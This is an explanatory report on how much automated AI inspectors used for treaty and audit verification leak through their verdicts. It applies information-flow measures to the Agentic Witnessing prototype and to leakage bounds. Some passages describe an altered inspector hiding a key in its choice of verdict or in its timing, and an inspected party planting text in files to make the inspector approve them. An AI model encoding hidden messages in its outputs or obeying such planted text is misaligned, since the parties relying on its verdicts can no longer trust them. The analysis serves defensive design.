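# Secret leakage through the verdicts and queries of automated inspectors

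## What an automated inspector is and where secrets can escape

An automated inspector is an AI system that reads a developer's private code, data and records and reports whether they comply with a rule. It releases only a verdict, chosen from a short list fixed in advance, such as pass, fail or unsure. This lets an outsider check a claim about an AI system without seeing how the developer built it. But the verdict depends on the private material, so whoever receives it learns something about that material. Leakage is how much an observer learns about a secret from what the inspection releases.

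So far, automated inspectors exist as proposals and prototypes, though interest in them is growing. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers on how third parties can produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (November 2026), Lifland proposed that AI companies regularly report what they use their computing power for, and that outside auditors verify the reports.

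### The three roles

The inspected party is the developer or state that owns the material. The requesting party is the regulator, rival or treaty partner that wants assurance and receives the verdicts. The inspector stands between them. Much of the literature uses terms from cryptography, calling the inspected party the prover and the requesting party the verifier. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, the operator of a computing cluster proves to an auditor that no undeclared work ran on it.

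The two outer parties have conflicting aims. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust other states to do the same, so the checks have to work even against a state determined to hide a violation. They also warn that unrestrained verification could compromise sensitive information, above all models, data and code. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that states worry that rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies worry that competitors will obtain the insights behind their lead. This conflict already affects voluntary assessments. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluator had found most informative.

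Arms control has traditionally relied on human inspectors, who see a great deal and remember it. Harack argues that software is better suited to the job because programmers can write it to retain and transmit nothing beyond the result, and both sides can examine every byte of it. That argument applies only partly to an AI inspector. Both sides can read the program that runs a large language model, but nobody can prove by reading the model's billions of numerical weights that it will behave as intended.

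### A model as trusted third party

Suppose two people want to know which of them earns more, and neither will tell the other. They can whisper their incomes to a third person, who announces the answer. But the third person then knows both incomes, as Schneier observes in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025). *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a capable machine learning model in that person's place. Two months earlier, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had raised a similar possibility for treaties, in which an AI system that both sides trust could evaluate a model on their behalf.

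In Shumailov and colleagues' simplest example, the two people agree on a model and on a prompt that asks for the word "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. They also agree that A and B must be 32-bit integers and that the model may output only those two words, a condition called restricted input and output. The second condition is explicit information flow, which means that the parties settle beforehand what data can reach the model and where its answer can go, and have a way to check that the agreed model and prompt are in use. The third is statelessness, which means that the model keeps nothing from one use to the next. Otherwise, one party's data could appear in a later answer. All of this assumes that the model is trustworthy and able to do the task.

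One of their examples is an automated inspector, though they don't call it that. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted, and the business does not want to show its systems. The two agree on a model and a prompt. The model reads the code and the description of the database access, and can output only YES or NO.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on proofs. A request in ordinary language is often too imprecise for anyone to prove that the model has carried it out. To test capability, they generated a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 nodes and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether a given colouring used three colours with no two neighbouring nodes alike. The model was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. That model is now several generations old, and models succeeded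 more often when they wrote a program to do the check, so the result is better evidence about how to set up an inspector than about whether one can work. In March 2025, Schneier called the whole idea "mostly science fiction today", thirteen months before a working prototype appeared.

### Sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Whoever runs a model can ordinarily read whatever it reads. A trusted execution environment prevents this by running the program in a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot inspect. When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. A remote party then compares this fingerprint with that of the program it approved, and breaks off if the two differ. This check is called attestation. Scher and Thiergart describe how treaty partners could use such hardware to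 run only code that both have approved, without either gaining access to the other's sensitive data. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the principle by inspecting code together and then running it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack, like Scher and Thiergart, doubts that current chips would withstand a determined attack by a great power.

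A zero-knowledge proof convinces the requesting party that a mathematical statement is true, conveys nothing else, and needs no sealed chip. The classic example is the colouring problem, in which the inspected party wants to prove that it knows a valid three-colouring of a public graph without showing it. It swaps the three colours around at random, locks each node's colour in a digital envelope, and lets the requesting party choose two neighbouring nodes to open. The two colours differ, and because of the random swap they reveal nothing about the original colouring. The parties repeat this with fresh swaps until anyone without a valid colouring would almost certainly have had to open a matching pair.

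The method requires an exact statement, and "this code implements the algorithm in the paper" is not exact enough. It also takes a lot of computation for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves a response came from the model the provider had committed to. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. If that overhead falls, a developer could in principle run an agreed inspector on its own files and prove that the verdict was genuine.

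Both techniques hide everything except the answer, but the answer itself reveals information. In the income example, the poorer person learns a minimum for the other's income, however good the sealing. Shumailov and colleagues define privacy as no party learning any information about another's data. Taken literally, that definition rules out any informative answer. Even a flawless proof that a training run stayed below some size gives a rival an upper limit on the run's size. A rival who may choose forty such statements, one after another, can estimate the size very closely.

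### Agentic Witnessing, a working prototype

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an inspector of this kind, built and tested at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder.

1. The inspected party signs a ticket. This contains a one-time random number, the time, the party's public key and two caps: how many queries the requesting party may put (40 in Rowstron's example) and how many file requests the inspector may make for each query (50).
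2. The inspected party starts the inspector inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware signs a statement that ties the inspector's program to this ticket, and both parties check it.
3. The inspected party computes a fingerprint of every file and signs the list. If a file later fails to match its fingerprint, the inspector aborts.
4. The requesting party sends a query. Its own AI agent breaks a broad question into small ones and chooses each in the light of the earlier answers.
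5. The inspector examines the material with three tools, which list files, read a file and search the collection.
6. The inspector returns true, false, unsure or error. A hard-coded filter blocks anything else, and the requesting party receives no reasons.
7. At the end the inspector writes a full report of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the inspected party can open it.

Throughout the inspection, the inspector and the inspected party sign a running fingerprint of their exchanges. The inspected party could still plant text in its files that instructs the inspector to approve them. Rowstron accepts that this may work, but the attempt leaves signed evidence.

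Queries are capped because a requesting party could otherwise ask for a secret one bit at a time. Rowstron calculates that forty queries with four possible answers each can reveal at most about 80 bits per session.

For the main test, Rowstron took 21 computer science papers with published code, treated the code as private, and had the system answer five broad questions about each. Given the right paper, the system found that the code implemented the paper in 18 cases, partially implemented it in two, and did not implement it in one. It found good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results in 19 cases. Rowstron examined the five unexpected answers and thought them correct. For example, one repository lacked the operating system modifications its paper described. As a negative control, Rowstron then gave the requesting party's agent a wrong paper, chosen at random from the same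 set, and the system answered "no" to both questions in all 21 cases.

The other three questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. None of them mentions the paper, so the answers should have stayed the same when the paper changed, but 18 of the 63 (29%) did not. Rowstron puts the share at under 20%, which is right only if the total includes the answers on whether the code matched the paper and produced its results. Verdicts on loosely worded questions are therefore noisy, which matters a good deal if a treaty depends on them. Rowstron also compared the verdicts with those of a coding tool that had full access to the files. The tool agreed on every answer about the papers and disagreed on 11 of the rest, but it came from the same Gemini family as the inspector and may make the same mistakes.

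The 21 audits took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 queries each. Seven needed more than 40 queries, so a cap of 40 would have cut them short unless each broad question counted as a separate session. In that case, the ceiling on leakage would apply five times, once per session.

The test provides much less evidence about secrecy than about accuracy. The test computer had no suitable sealed hardware, so Rowstron emulated it, and the inspector sent what it read to a remote Gemini model. Rowstron also verified the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, and found no way for an outsider to obtain the protected files. This kind of analysis treats each file as either obtained or not, so it doesn't cover an attacker who infers part of a file's content from the verdicts. When Rowstron had the system inspect its own code for attempts to extract information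 through it, the verdict was that there was a low-quality attempt.

The audits show how much a series of one-word answers can reveal. From the replies about one repository, the requesting party's agent wrote a paragraph that named the language of the main component, listed three learning methods it used, described how the code embedded one kind of program inside another, and said which parts were missing. The agent had the paper to guide its questions, and a competitor could use a good guess about a rival's design in the same way.

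### A developer under a training limit

Suppose a developer has accepted a treaty limit of 10^26 operations (elementary arithmetic steps) on any training run. Limits of this form are a standard example in the verification literature, though Baker and colleagues caution that proving a run stayed under a threshold does not prove that the threshold makes anyone safer. The number is also close to current practice. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less. The requesting party is a treaty partner whose own companies compete with the developer. An inspector reads the developer's training code and logs, and can answer pass, fail or unsure. Checking compliance with the treaty requires finding out only whether any run exceeded the limit.

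The developer has four secrets in the material the inspector can reach. The first is the exact size of its largest run, say 6 × 10^25 operations, from which a rival could judge how efficiently the developer trains. The second is its training recipe, one of 16 that experts consider plausible. The third is a 256-bit key, a random string of 256 ones and zeros that unlocks the developer's encrypted storage. The fourth is the model weights, the many billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. These secrets differ enormously in length. Four well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one recipe among 16, while the weights of a large model run to trillions of bits.

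### Five routes of leakage

The requesting party can extract secrets most directly by choosing its questions. The treaty partner asks whether the run exceeded 5 × 10^25 operations, then 7.5 × 10^25, and closes in on the true figure, instead of asking whether the run exceeded 10^26. Each query seems a reasonable check on compliance, and the inspector answers every one honestly.

Leaking a key through the choice of verdict requires an inspector that someone has built or altered for that purpose. When the logs are ambiguous, "pass" and "unsure" may both be defensible, and the inspector can be made to choose between them according to the next digit of the key. An accomplice who sees the verdicts can then read off the key, even though all the questions are proper. A written report can hold a much longer hidden message than a one-word verdict.

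Side effects can reveal a secret even when the inspector is honest. The time an answer takes, the amount of data sent over the network and whether an error occurs can all depend on the protected material. In Rowstron's audit of the system's own code, a query that needed two file requests took 16 seconds, and one that needed 13 took 126 seconds. Anyone able to observe these signals can use them, including the company that hosts the machine. If a corrupted inspector delays its answers on purpose, the delay should be classed with chosen outputs, because a remedy has to address the inspector's freedom to choose as well as the timing.

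An inspection can also leave behind logs, temporary copies, reports or a model trained on the inspected data. Anyone who holds this material, or steals it later, can exploit it. In Rowstron's prototype, that would include the provider of the remote model, which received the contents of files.

Finally, questions can leak the asker's secrets to the inspected party. Harack notes that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and that a developer who sees the tests in advance can train a model to pass them while defeating their purpose. A query may also reveal what the requesting party already knows. If the treaty partner asks about a particular computing cluster on a particular weekend, the developer learns that someone has been watching the cluster or has leaked information about it.

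## Measuring how much an answer reveals

A developer that admits an inspector needs to know how much each verdict will reveal. Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measure this in bits. Their measures can give very different results for the same verdict.

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, considers a program that takes in a secret and produces an output that an adversary can see. The adversary knows how the program works and how likely each value of the secret was to begin with (the prior). In an inspection, the program is the inspector answering a query, and the output is its verdict. Smith treats leakage as the adversary's uncertainty before the output minus their uncertainty after it. Measures of leakage differ in how they define uncertainty.

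The simplest inspector to analyse is deterministic, so it always gives the same material the same verdict. Its verdicts sort the possible secrets into groups. An adversary who sees "fail" knows that the secret is in the group that fails, but not which member of the group it is. If only one verdict is possible, all the secrets are in one group and the verdict leaks nothing.

### Average uncertainty and the chance of a correct guess

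Shannon entropy is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that an adversary would need, on average, to identify the secret. For a secret X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = Σ p(x) × log2(1/p(x)).

For 16 equally likely training recipes, this comes to 4 bits. The Shannon leakage from an output Y, also known as mutual information, is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

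where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains after the output, averaged over all possible outputs. It answers the question of how far the output reduces the adversary's uncertainty on average. For a deterministic inspector it equals the entropy of the verdict itself, so a verdict that everyone expects leaks little.

Smith objects that average uncertainty can be very high even when the adversary has a good chance of guessing the secret in one try. Smith therefore starts from that chance. Before the output, the best guess is the most probable value, so the chance of success is V(X) = max p(x). After the output it is

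V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) × max p(x|y),

which adds up the best guesses for each output y, weighted by how often that output occurs. Min-entropy leakage is log2 of the ratio V(X|Y)/V(X). It answers the question of how much the output improves a single guess, and each bit doubles the chance of success.

Suppose a requesting party considers 1,000 training configurations equally likely, and ten of them would break the treaty limit. The verdict is "fail" 1% of the time, so its Shannon leakage is 0.01 × log2(100) + 0.99 × log2(1/0.99), or about 0.08 bits. Min-entropy leakage depends on how much the verdict improves the requesting party's chance of guessing the configuration in one try. Before the verdict, that chance is 1 in 1,000. A "fail" leaves ten candidates and a "pass" leaves 990, so the chance after the verdict is 0.01 × 1/10 + 0.99 × 1/990, or 2 in 1,000. The chance doubles, so the min-entropy leakage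 is 1 bit, more than twelve times the Shannon leakage.

That 1 bit does not depend on how rare failure is. Smith proves that when the inspector is deterministic and all values of the secret are equally likely, min-entropy leakage is log2 of the number of possible verdicts. A rare verdict adds as much to the leakage as a common one because it rules out more values of the secret.

Smith gives a more alarming example of the disagreement. Suppose the secret is a random string of 64 binary digits. An all-or-nothing program outputs the whole string if its last three digits are 0, and otherwise outputs the number 1. A partial program always outputs the last nine digits. By Shannon's measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks 8.2 bits and the partial program 9, so the partial program looks slightly worse. But the all-or-nothing program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the partial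 program leaves the adversary with one chance in 2^55 of guessing it. Min-entropy leakage reflects the danger of a correct guess much better, at about 61 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 for the partial one.

Both measures average over the possible outputs, which is appropriate for a developer deciding whether to accept a query. Afterwards, the developer may care more about the verdict it actually received. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) addresses leakage from a single output. In the treaty example, a "pass" rules out ten of the thousand configurations and reduces the entropy by 0.014 bits, while a "fail" rules out 990 and reduces it by 6.6 bits.

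### Weighing guesses by what they are worth

Min-entropy leakage can also give the same value to programs that pose different threats. Smith considers another program, which always outputs all of the secret except its last three bits. It leaks 61 bits, the same as the all-or-nothing program. An adversary who is allowed eight tries would prefer this program, since eight tries are enough to find the secret. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more useful, because it lets the adversary guess only when certain.

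Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, deal with this by letting the analyst state what the adversary wants. A gain function g(w, x) gives the value to the adversary of making guess w when the secret is x. The guess can be a value close to the secret, a part of it, a property of it, or a list of several candidates. The adversary's best expected gain before the output is

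Vg(X) = max over w of Σ p(x) × g(w, x).

After the output, the adversary can choose a different guess for each y, and the expected gain becomes

Vg(X|Y) = Σ over y of [max over w of Σ p(x) × p(y|x) × g(w, x)].

Leakage under the gain function is log2 of the ratio Vg(X|Y)/Vg(X). It measures how much the output increases this particular adversary's expected gain. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) shows that min-entropy leakage is the special case in which an exactly right guess is worth 1 and any other guess is worth 0.

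In the example of a thousand configurations, the same verdict can leak quite different amounts to different adversaries:

- An adversary with twenty tries at the configuration succeeds with probability 0.02 before the verdict and 0.03 after it, so the leakage is log2(1.5), or 0.58 bits.
- An adversary who only wants to say whether the developer complies could already be right 99% of the time by answering "yes". The verdict makes the answer certain, and the leakage is 0.014 bits.
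- Suppose exposing a real violation is worth 99 times as much to the adversary as correctly confirming compliance. The expected gain then rises from 0.99 to 1.98, and the leakage is 1 bit.

A developer therefore has to decide whose gain to measure. The chapter *Posterior vulnerability and leakage* (2020) in the textbook *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* likewise explains that the choice of gain function depends on the circumstances, the adversary, and how much the owner values keeping the secret hidden.

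### A ceiling that needs no prior

A developer seldom knows what its rivals already believe or want. Channel capacity avoids the need to know their beliefs, because it is the largest leakage that a given inspector and query could cause under any prior. Shannon leakage and min-entropy leakage each have their own capacity, and the second is called min-capacity. For a deterministic inspector, both capacities equal log2 of the number of possible verdicts. The 1% verdict has a Shannon capacity of 1 bit, because another requesting party might have thought failure as likely as success.

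If the inspector sometimes errs, min-capacity is log2 Σ_y max_x p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability of verdict y given secret x. The sum adds each verdict's highest probability under any secret. With two verdicts and a wrong answer one time in ten, this is log2(0.9 + 0.9), or about 0.85 bits.

Min-capacity also limits leakage under every gain function. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) recounts this result, called the "miracle" theorem, and *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes min-capacity as the most robust estimate of leakage for that reason. A slightly weaker version is easy to prove. In the formula for Vg(X|Y), no probability p(y|x) exceeds 1, so if gains are never negative, each verdict contributes at most Vg(X), the gain the adversary could expect without any verdict. With n possible verdicts, the total is at most n times Vg(X),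 and the leakage is at most log2 n. This argument works for any prior and nonnegative gain function, even if the inspector answers at random or dishonestly.

### Forty queries and 80 bits

The same reasoning extends to a whole session. Call the sequence of verdicts that the requesting party receives the transcript. With K queries and A permitted answers to each, at most A^K transcripts are possible. The session as a whole then works like one verdict chosen from a list of A^K, and it can leak at most

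log2(A^K) = K × log2 A bits.

Agentic Witnessing has 40 queries and four permitted answers to each, which gives a ceiling of 40 × 2 = 80 bits. The longest of Rowstron's test audits used 54 queries, which would raise the ceiling to 108 bits. The ceiling is also slightly higher if the inspector can stop early, as it does when a file fails its fingerprint check, because the stopping point is then an output too. Counting every transcript of up to 40 verdicts gives 80.4 bits.

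The bound also holds for adaptive queries, although an adversary who reacts to earlier answers can learn more than one who follows a fixed list. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, represent such an adversary's plan as a tree in which each branching point is a query and each branch from it is an answer. The plan and the answers so far determine the next query, so the queries reveal nothing about the secret beyond what the answers reveal. A tree 40 queries deep with four branches at each point has 4^40 paths, whichever queries the adversary chooses. If the adversary picks some queries at random, those random choices are independent of the secret.

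Adaptivity affects how close the adversary gets to the ceiling. Suppose the developer's largest run has one of 16 possible sizes, and the requesting party may ask only whether it exceeds some threshold. Four thresholds fixed in advance can separate the sizes into at most five groups, which yields at most 2.3 bits. Four adaptive thresholds, each halving the remaining range, identify the exact size, yielding the full 4 bits. A fixed list would need 15 thresholds to do the same. Boreale and Pampaloni prove more generally that, for inspectors that keep no memory between queries, a fixed list can do as well as any adaptive plan if it is allowed to be longer by a factor of up to the number of different queries available.

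The type of query also affects how much a series of answers can reveal. Smith compares asking whether the secret exceeds a certain value with asking whether it equals that value. By min-entropy, a single query of either kind leaks 1 bit about a uniformly distributed secret. But k greater-than tests can divide the possible secrets into 2^k groups, while k equality tests can produce only k + 1. Adding up the leakage of single queries gives a valid upper bound, but it can be far above the actual leakage.

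### When failures are rare

A developer that mostly complies will produce long runs of "pass", and there are far fewer such transcripts than the bound allows for. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this fact in a different field. Data analysts often reserve some data to test their models on. If they test repeatedly and adjust their models to the results, they end up fitting the reserved data, which then no longer provides a reliable test. Dwork and colleagues propose several remedies, including a procedure called SparseValidate, which relies on the short description that a record of mostly successful tests has.

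The same method applies to a session of up to 40 queries, each answered pass or fail, that the inspector ends at the second failure. One transcript has no failures, 40 have one failure, since it can occur at any of 40 places, and 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 have two. The total is 821 transcripts, or about 9.7 bits (log2 821), compared with 40 bits if any mixture of passes and failures could occur. More answers or less detail change the count as follows.

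| What the requesting party can receive from 40 queries | Possible transcripts | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Four answers, any mixture | 4^40 | 80 |
| Pass or fail, any mixture | 2^40 | 40 |
| Four answers, at most two other than "true" | 7,141 | 12.8 |
| Pass, fail or unsure, at most two other than "pass" | 3,201 | 11.6 |
| Pass or fail, at most two failures | 821 | 9.7 |
| Only the number of failures | 41 | 5.4 |

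The last row follows Smith's election example. If officials announce only how many of k voters chose a candidate, the announcement has k + 1 possible values, and the chance of guessing everybody's vote falls quickly as k grows. With six voters who each choose at random between two candidates, that chance is 7 in 64.

The figure of 9.7 bits holds only if the inspector enforces the limit, because the requesting party chooses the queries and can pick ones that fail half the time. A rival reading a key one digit at a time would cause a failure on about half the digits, so the limit would end the session after four queries on average. The rival could word its queries to fail less often, but the session would still have at most 821 possible outcomes.

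Enforcement would cut short only a small share of honest inspections. If each of the 40 checks fails independently 1% of the time, a second failure would occur in about one session in 16. The Shannon leakage of the 40 verdicts would then be 3.2 bits, less than the 9.7 bits found by counting transcripts. But the lower figure holds only if the 1% estimate is right, while the count requires no estimate.

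### Is 80 bits safe?

Rowstron concludes that the cap makes it infeasible to reconstruct secrets such as model weights or 256-bit keys. This is correct for one random key and one session. Before the session, any guess at the key has a 2^-256 chance of being right. The adversary's final guess may depend on the transcript, but 2^80 possible transcripts allow at most 2^80 different guesses, so the chance that the final guess is right is at most 2^80 × 2^-256, or 2^-176. In effect, 176 bits of the key remain unknown, and a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would still need more than 10^27 years on average to find the key. The bound follows from a theorem by Dwork and colleagues, who show that a small number of possible transcripts limits the probability of any bad outcome, even when the analyst chooses each step in response to the last.

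Rowstron states the 80 bits as a limit on Shannon leakage, which would be a poor guarantee by itself. Dwork and colleagues point out that low mutual information does not make bad events improbable enough. An inspector that printed a complete 256-bit key in one random session out of a hundred, and nothing in the others, would leak only 2.6 bits by Shannon's measure. The count of transcripts rules out such an inspector, because being able to print any possible key requires 2^256 different outputs.

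The 2^-176 is an average over transcripts, so an adversary may get lucky and learn more. If a query asks whether the key is one particular string, the answer "true" reveals the whole key, though this almost never happens. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the transcript multiplies the probability of every candidate secret by no more than the number of possible transcripts divided by β. For an 80-bit session and a risk β of one in a million, that limit is about 2^100, so the key would still have at least about 156 unknown bits in all but one session in a million.

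The claim is much weaker for other secrets. In the worst case, a session that leaked 80 bits of a 128-bit key, a common length, would leave 48 bits unknown. That is about 280 trillion candidates, which a machine testing a billion keys a second could try in just over three days. More importantly, 80 bits could reveal twenty separate 4-bit secrets, such as which of 16 training recipes a developer uses, and some of a developer's most valuable secrets may be that short.

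An honest inspector will answer most plain yes-or-no questions with true or false, so forty questions yield about 40 bits, enough to determine ten such secrets. To get the full 80 bits, the requesting party would need queries that make all four answers equally likely, or an accomplice who has altered the inspector to use all four as a code. The 80-bit ceiling applies to the altered inspector too, so it limits how much information can be hidden in the choice of verdict.

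### What the bound leaves out

The 80 bits apply to one session. The number of possible transcripts multiplies with each session, so the bits add up. Three sessions could reduce a 256-bit key to 65,536 candidates, and a fourth could identify the key. Rowstron's inspector keeps no memory between sessions, which protects the material but prevents the inspector from noticing that a new session continues an old one. The inspected party signs the ticket for each session and would have to keep the running total itself.

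A cap on each recipient also does not limit what several recipients learn together. Five treaty partners with 40 queries each could divide the questions among themselves, share the answers, and obtain up to 400 bits. The developer would have to treat them as a single adversary unless it had good reason to think they would not cooperate.

The damage that a given number of leaked bits can do depends on what the recipient already knows. Three bits multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most eight. For a random 256-bit key, the chance rises from 2^-256 to at most 2^-253, which is still negligible. But if a rival has already narrowed a training recipe to eight equally likely candidates, three bits can identify the right one. A developer that relies on a bound on leaked bits therefore also needs to estimate what its rivals know from publications, former employees or earlier inspections.

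A verdict can also reveal something about a secret outside the inspected files. If two developers buy their training data from the same supplier, an answer about one developer's data is also evidence about the other's. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* calls this Dalenius leakage and gives a formula for it. The ceiling on the number of bits still holds because there are no additional transcripts, but some of the leaked information may be about a company that never agreed to an inspection.

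K × log2 A counts only verdicts, but the requesting party may receive or observe more. If it can distinguish eight different response times, each answer may carry 3 extra bits, which raises the ceiling for forty queries from 80 bits to 200. In Rowstron's design, the requesting party also receives the encrypted final report. It cannot read the report but can see its length, which could add 20 bits if there are a million possible lengths. Each verdict also comes with a signed certificate that depends on the running fingerprint of everything the inspector has read. An adversary who could reconstruct all of it except one short secret could, in principle, try each possible value of the secret until the signature matched.

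## Which AI development secrets lose most from a few leaked bits

Limiting a leak to 80 bits protects a secret only if those bits are of little use to a rival. How useful they are depends on how long the secret is, how much a partial answer helps, and how quickly the information goes out of date.

### Length, partial answers and decay

How much a few leaked bits matter depends on how many bits a rival still lacks, which can be far fewer than the file contains. If a developer derives a 256-bit key from one of a million common passwords, an attacker who knows this lacks only about 20 bits. Training code runs to millions of bits, but a rival with good code of its own may want only the one unusual idea in it. A training dataset can hold trillions of words, but a list of its sources and their proportions might fit in a few hundred bits.

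Some secrets are useful to a rival even in small pieces. For example, learning that a training run used more than 5 × 10^25 operations improves a rival's estimate of the run's total compute. A partly leaked cryptographic key, however, is no use to an attacker until so few bits remain unknown that a computer can try every possibility. Partly leaked model weights are much the same in practice, because a model with nearly all its weights missing does not work.

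Developers can make some secrets worthless themselves, by replacing a key the day after an inspection or fixing a security flaw. The knowledge that a method works loses its value only as other developers find out. Release plans lose their value on the release date, and weights lose theirs as better models appear. Personal records in a dataset may stay sensitive for as long as the people they describe are alive.

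The table lists secrets roughly by how much harm a few well-chosen bits could do, from most to least. The order is a judgement, and the lengths are illustrative. Architecture means a model's internal layout, and hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that the developer chooses before training.

| Secret | Bits a rival lacks | What a few bits give the rival | When the value ends |
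|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that a method works | 1 | The whole secret | When other developers find out |
| An unpatched flaw | 10 to pick out one component among 1,000 | A much smaller area to search | When the developer fixes it |
| Architecture and hyperparameters | 30 for ten choices with eight plausible values each | Fewer expensive trials | When better designs replace them |
| Size of the largest run | About 5 to fix it within 10% over a tenfold range | A better estimate of training efficiency | Gradually, as newer runs overtake it |
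| Release plans | 3.6 for one month out of 12 | Time to prepare a competing product | On the release date |
| Code | Millions, though its main idea may take only tens | Little, unless they identify the idea | As the developer rewrites it |
| Datasets | Trillions, though the list of sources is short | Little, unless they identify a source | Slowly, and for personal data perhaps never |
| A random key | 256 | Nothing until few bits remain unknown | When the developer replaces it |
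| Weights | Trillions | Nothing | As better models appear |

These secrets overlap because the weights file also reveals the architecture. An inspector that can read the weights can therefore answer questions about the number of layers. Eighty bits of well-chosen facts about the file could describe much of the design, even though 80 raw digits from it are useless to a rival.

### One bit of the recipe against 80 bits of the weights

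In the running example, the developer uses one of 16 training recipes that a rival considers equally plausible. Suppose the rival can find the right one only by trying them in turn, at $10 million a trial. It would need 8.5 trials on average. If one leaked bit rules out half the recipes, the average falls to 4.5, which saves the rival $40 million on average.

A gain function, which states how much each guess is worth to an adversary, can express this. Here the guess w is the order in which the rival tries the recipes, and the gain is the saving compared with running all 16 trials:

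g(w, x) = $10 million × (16 − position of recipe x in the order w).

The expected gain is $75 million without the leaked bit and $115 million with it.

Now suppose the model itself is worth $10 billion to the rival, and its weights take up 8 trillion bits, or 500 billion numbers of 16 bits each. If only an exact copy has value, 80 bits are worth practically nothing, because the rival has no real chance of guessing the rest. Under a far more generous gain function, each correct bit would be worth an equal share of the $10 billion. Eighty bits are one part in 100 billion of the file, so they would be worth at most ten cents.

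The two leaks rank in the opposite order when measured in bits. Min-entropy leakage is 80 bits for the weights, if every possible file is equally likely, and 1 bit for the recipe. Under the gain function for trials, the recipe leak is only log2(115/75), or 0.62 bits. All these figures come from ratios, so they don't depend on the size of the stakes. The recipe leak would still be 0.62 bits if each trial cost one dollar. To compare the harm from different secrets, a developer needs the difference in expected gain, called additive leakage, which here is $40 million for the recipe and at most ten cents for the weights.

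The value of each further bit depends on the rival's resources. For a rival who can pay for many trials, the second bit saves another $20 million, the third $10 million and the fourth $5 million, so the first bit does the most damage. A rival who can afford only one trial starts with a 1 in 16 chance of success, and each bit doubles it. For that rival, the fourth bit is the most valuable because it raises the chance from one half to certainty.

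### What developers withhold and disclose

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system for rival states in which computers inside the developer's facility re-run samples of its work and release a minimal result. Because some of those computers belong to the requesting party and process weights, customer data and training data, Cankaya warns in a footnote that "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential". The footnote gives no example. Nine bits of raw weights would harm nobody, so the warning holds only if the material also contains short secrets. For instance, nine bits could identify one recipe among 512.

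The information developers withhold is better evidence of which secrets they think are short and valuable. METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is an unusually well documented case. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says they also saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with forecasts of a future model's results.

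METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR quotes Anthropic as saying that its redactions of the underlying evidence were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz regrets that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

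Anthropic thus revealed a few bits about how fast it was improving and withheld much of the evidence about why. METR says some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. A brief description can give away a secret only if the secret is short, so at least some of the withheld facts were probably short. The redactions are evidence of what Anthropic feared revealing, which may differ from what would have helped a rival. A company also has little reason to limit its redactions, since much of the harm from them falls on the public. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

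Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the kind of fact that AI companies usually keep secret for competitive reasons. When Anthropic disclosed it, a month after METR's assessment, Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the matter too important to keep secret, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

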